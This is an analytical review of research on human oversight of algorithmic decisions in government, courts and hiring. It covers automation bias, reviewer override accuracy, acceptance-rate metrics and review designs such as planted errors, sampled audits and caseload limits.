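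### Green's critique

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by software, so an agency can avoid the restriction by adding a nominal review. Others require that officials remain free to depart from the software's output. The strictest require meaningful oversight, which usually means that the reviewer is allowed to override the system, understands how it works and weighs other evidence.

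Green argues that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. People allowed to override an algorithm tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explaining the output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. London police officers using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. Green also sees a contradiction in the reviewer's job. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

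Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. The promise also shifts blame onto lower-ranking staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen the system.

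*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a public register of government algorithms, which states that caseworkers have the final say over a decision-support tool called Avola. The article calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers may see the tool's output as objective or feel pressure to accept it.

Green would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. He doesn't want governments to remove the reviewers and let the software decide. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, similarly proposes using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

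### Replies to the critique

Human review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links it to accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. An official can show mercy to someone whose score is accurate, and answer questions about the decision afterwards. Green has a good response on accountability, because the official who has to answer may have had no say in choosing the system, but his response on empathy is weaker.

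Officials may also defer to software less than Green's critique suggests. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed public officials about their decision tools and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. But officials who were influenced by a score without realising it would also tell an interviewer that they used their own judgement.

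Giving a person an automated tool can also improve decisions, even if the person rarely catches the tool's mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk assessment. The odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower with the tools than without them, and the odds of reoffending were 15 per cent lower. If courts had previously jailed half of all defendants, they would now jail about 39 per cent. Because the studies were observational, other reforms may account for some of the difference.

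Green's critique is most convincing for predictions. A judge deciding on bail cannot look up whether the defendant will come back to court. But the ICE staff who ended Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's student record could have caught the error by reading the word "DISMISSED" in their own spreadsheet. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. A duty to corroborate, like California's, is therefore more realistic when the output is a fact that somebody can check. Green himself mentions that staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

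### Two experiments on biased hiring advice

In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The professionals earned more if they picked an applicant who had done well.

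The researchers gave 460 professionals no advice. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical, and they followed the discriminatory program as readily as the fair one. Both groups took little advice. Even when the program clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the program, whether it was fair or discriminatory.

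Even this weak influence affected who got the job. Without advice, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair program removed that preference, and the discriminatory one turned it into a preference for men. People can therefore pass on a program's bias even if they resist its advice most of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed more algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a program's advice, than automation bias.

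Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement. They recruited 575 people online, who were not professional recruiters, and got usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications; two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was a decoy whose work history was in a different occupation. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could set its bias.

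The next table gives the share of choices with a white majority for well-paid jobs.

| Advice | White majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| No racial preference | 49% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Moderate preference for the other group | 25% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

The most biased advice moved the result by about 40 percentage points in either direction. In some conditions, participants who said the recommendations were poor or unimportant still changed their choices a great deal.

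The experiment probably exaggerates how readily people would accept a bad candidate. The four serious candidates were about equally good and each participant had to choose three, so following the computer was a reasonable way to break a tie. No single choice was a mistake, and as with the Home Office's visa ratings, the bias is visible only across many decisions.

One group mostly ignored its advice and the other mostly took it, but neither protected applicants from a biased program. The groups may have responded differently because the two studies measured agreement differently, and because the professionals in Europe had money at stake and real differences between applicants to consider.

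### When people overrule the software

How often people disagree with software would matter less if they did so when it was wrong. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this online with 292 people, who chose whether to take a prediction from an algorithm or from an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the prediction, and others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, and being able to adjust its prediction raised this by seven percentage points. But they were less likely to step in when the recommendation was least accurate, and letting them adjust predictions made the decisions worse.

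Real judges did not do much better on average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in an American city. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, so the researchers developed statistical methods to compare the judges with the algorithm. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random.

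The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less strongly to striking events. The result counts against a general right to override, but also against Green's more pessimistic passages, because it suggests that some officials are already good at review. A court or agency could look for that skill when it assigns reviewers, though it would need records of how their earlier decisions turned out.

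The recommendation itself also changes judges' decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect more blame if someone released against advice commits a crime. This fits the behaviour of ICE officers, who often overrode advice to release people and rarely overrode advice to detain them.

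Experiments are a limited guide to how reviewers behave in an office over several years. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the empirical work on oversight uses artificial tasks and indirect measures of success. Behaviour can also change as a tool becomes familiar. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. An agency that tests its reviewers only in the first month could therefore misjudge how they will use the tool later.

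### What a 95 per cent acceptance rate means

Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with software as a sign that the software is in effect determining the outcome. This can be unfair to a careful reviewer. For example, three reviewers who each accept 1,900 of 2,000 flags all have an acceptance rate of 95 per cent.

| Reviewer | Correct flags received | Wrong flags received | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected |
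|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1,900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Ben | 1,900 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Carla | 300 | 1,700 | 100 | 0 |

Ana catches every mistake and rejects no correct flags. Ben rejects files at random, so he catches only five of the 100 mistakes and clears 95 people whom the program had rightly flagged. Carla never rejects a correct flag, but her program is so poor that 1,600 wrong flags still go through. No reviewer who accepts 95 per cent of flags could protect most of the people on Carla's list.

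A manager who sees only the acceptance rate cannot tell these reviewers apart. If the manager demands that everyone reject 10 per cent of flags, Ana will have to clear 100 people even though she knows the program flagged them correctly. The useful figures are the share of wrong flags that a reviewer rejects and the share of correct flags that the reviewer accepts. To calculate them, the agency needs a set of cases for which it knows the right answer.

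Green would add that a program like Carla's needs replacing, however good its reviewers are.

### Judging before seeing the output

Green and *Trusting the Tool* both cite research in which reviewers were less likely to over-rely on software if they wrote down a provisional decision before seeing its output. This is probably because people who have already formed a view notice when the output contradicts it.

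Automation bias can be measured if reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, counted the cases in which a participant's correct first estimate became wrong after they saw a mistaken AI prediction. An employer could do the same count if it recorded managers' first decisions and later established which dismissals were justified.

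The method's main drawback is time, because the reviewer has to read the whole file instead of relying on the output. It also fails if the reviewer receives only flagged files, because being in the pile then marks a person as a suspect. The agency would have to mix in unflagged files, and if these made up half the pile, reviewers would read two files for every flag they checked. The method suits decisions that somebody would make anyway, such as a Houston principal's rating of a teacher's lessons.

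### Written reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Many systems, including the Home Office's enforcement tool, prompt for an explanation only when the reviewer disagrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort or when they had favourable attitudes to AI.

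Asking reviewers for reasons both when they accept the machine's decision and when they override it would at least make the effort equal. It would also let the person affected see what the reviewer relied on. The evidence for this design is indirect, since the labelling experiment tested the extra effort but not this remedy. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the practices that still need evaluation.

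Reviewers who spent five minutes writing about each of 2,000 flags would need about 167 hours. Much of that time would be wasted if they pasted in a stock phrase such as "consistent with risk score". A better form would ask which document they opened or whom they called, and what they learned that was not already in the software's output. An agency could reduce the writing time by requiring only that one fact.

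### Planted errors

An agency can add invented cases, each with a known mistake, to a reviewer's pile and count how many the reviewer catches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends using cases with known mistakes in training. Putting them into everyday work would also test reviewers when they are tired, bored or behind schedule.

In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants chose the unqualified decoy in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15 per cent, although the program never recommended it. The researchers excluded those trials from the analysis, so the 90 per cent figure comes only from trials in which people had passed the attention test. Planting an obvious mistake among the cases therefore tests whether reviewers are paying attention, but not whether they can resist a plausible bias. To test that, the planted cases have to resemble the system's actual mistakes,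 including subtle ones.

Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. The agency needs enough invented cases to judge each reviewer, and a reliable way to remove them before anybody receives a letter. Reviewers may learn to recognise the invented cases or resent them as traps, so it would be sensible to use early results for training rather than discipline.

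### Sampled audits

In an audit, a second person decides a random sample of cases again without seeing the first result. The sample has to include cases where the reviewer accepted the software's flag, because checking only those where the reviewer overruled the software would miss every software error the reviewer failed to catch. The Home Office's checks on asylum summaries are a partial example, since they covered the text of the summaries but not the caseworkers' decisions.

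Gaudeul and colleagues propose checking overrides for bias and monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI. In the hiring experiments, only such checks could have revealed the discrimination. An audit can also compare reviewers to find those who, like the best bail judges, use information the software lacks.

If an audit takes an hour per case, a sample of 300 takes 300 hours. A sample that size is enough to detect a common problem but not a rare one. If 1 per cent of accepted flags are wrong, it will contain about three wrong flags. Most people outside the sample don't benefit unless the agency looks for others with the same problem and reopens their cases. The auditor may also repeat the first reviewer's mistake when both read the same incomplete file, so for some cases the auditor should call the employer or the person concerned.

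### Limits on caseload

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that human control turns into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too many cases. It also says that reviewers' careers must not suffer because overriding the software slows the work down. These are design principles that the book did not test. Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes, so their experiment cannot show whether ten minutes would have helped.

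Still, reviewers need some minimum amount of time per case. A US official took fifteen minutes to order the termination of 735 student records. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would have taken one person about 31 eight-hour days.

Giving reviewers more time requires either more staff or longer queues. Longer queues can harm people such as asylum seekers who cannot work while they wait, or a driver whose account stays blocked until a reviewer is free. Where most of the flags are wrong, it is cheaper to raise the program's threshold and send reviewers fewer cases. Extra time also doesn't help reviewers who have no way to check the result, such as the Houston officials who could not test a teacher's score.

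### Delaying the effect until the person has answered

The person a system flags often has information that the system lacks. Green criticises the right to human intervention after an automated decision partly because the remedy can come after the harm. If a firing takes effect only after two weeks, a worker can send proof of medical leave while still being paid. The bail study offers indirect support for such a delay, because the judges who improved on the algorithm seemed to use relevant information that it did not have. None of the experiments described here tested a delay.

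Suppose a platform flags 100 drivers, 20 of them wrongly, and gives everyone 14 days to reply. If 12 of those 20 send convincing evidence, the delay saves their accounts. The 80 drivers it flagged correctly also keep working during the delay, for a total of 1,120 days. A company could accept that if the flags were for missed shifts. If they were for a stolen account or a credible threat of violence, it would need to act at once, hear the driver's side within days and pay for lost work if the flag was wrong.

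The other eight innocent drivers did not answer or could not prove their case. They may have changed their email address, struggled with the language or had no record of what happened. A delay protects them only if the reviewer investigates unanswered cases rather than treating silence as an admission.
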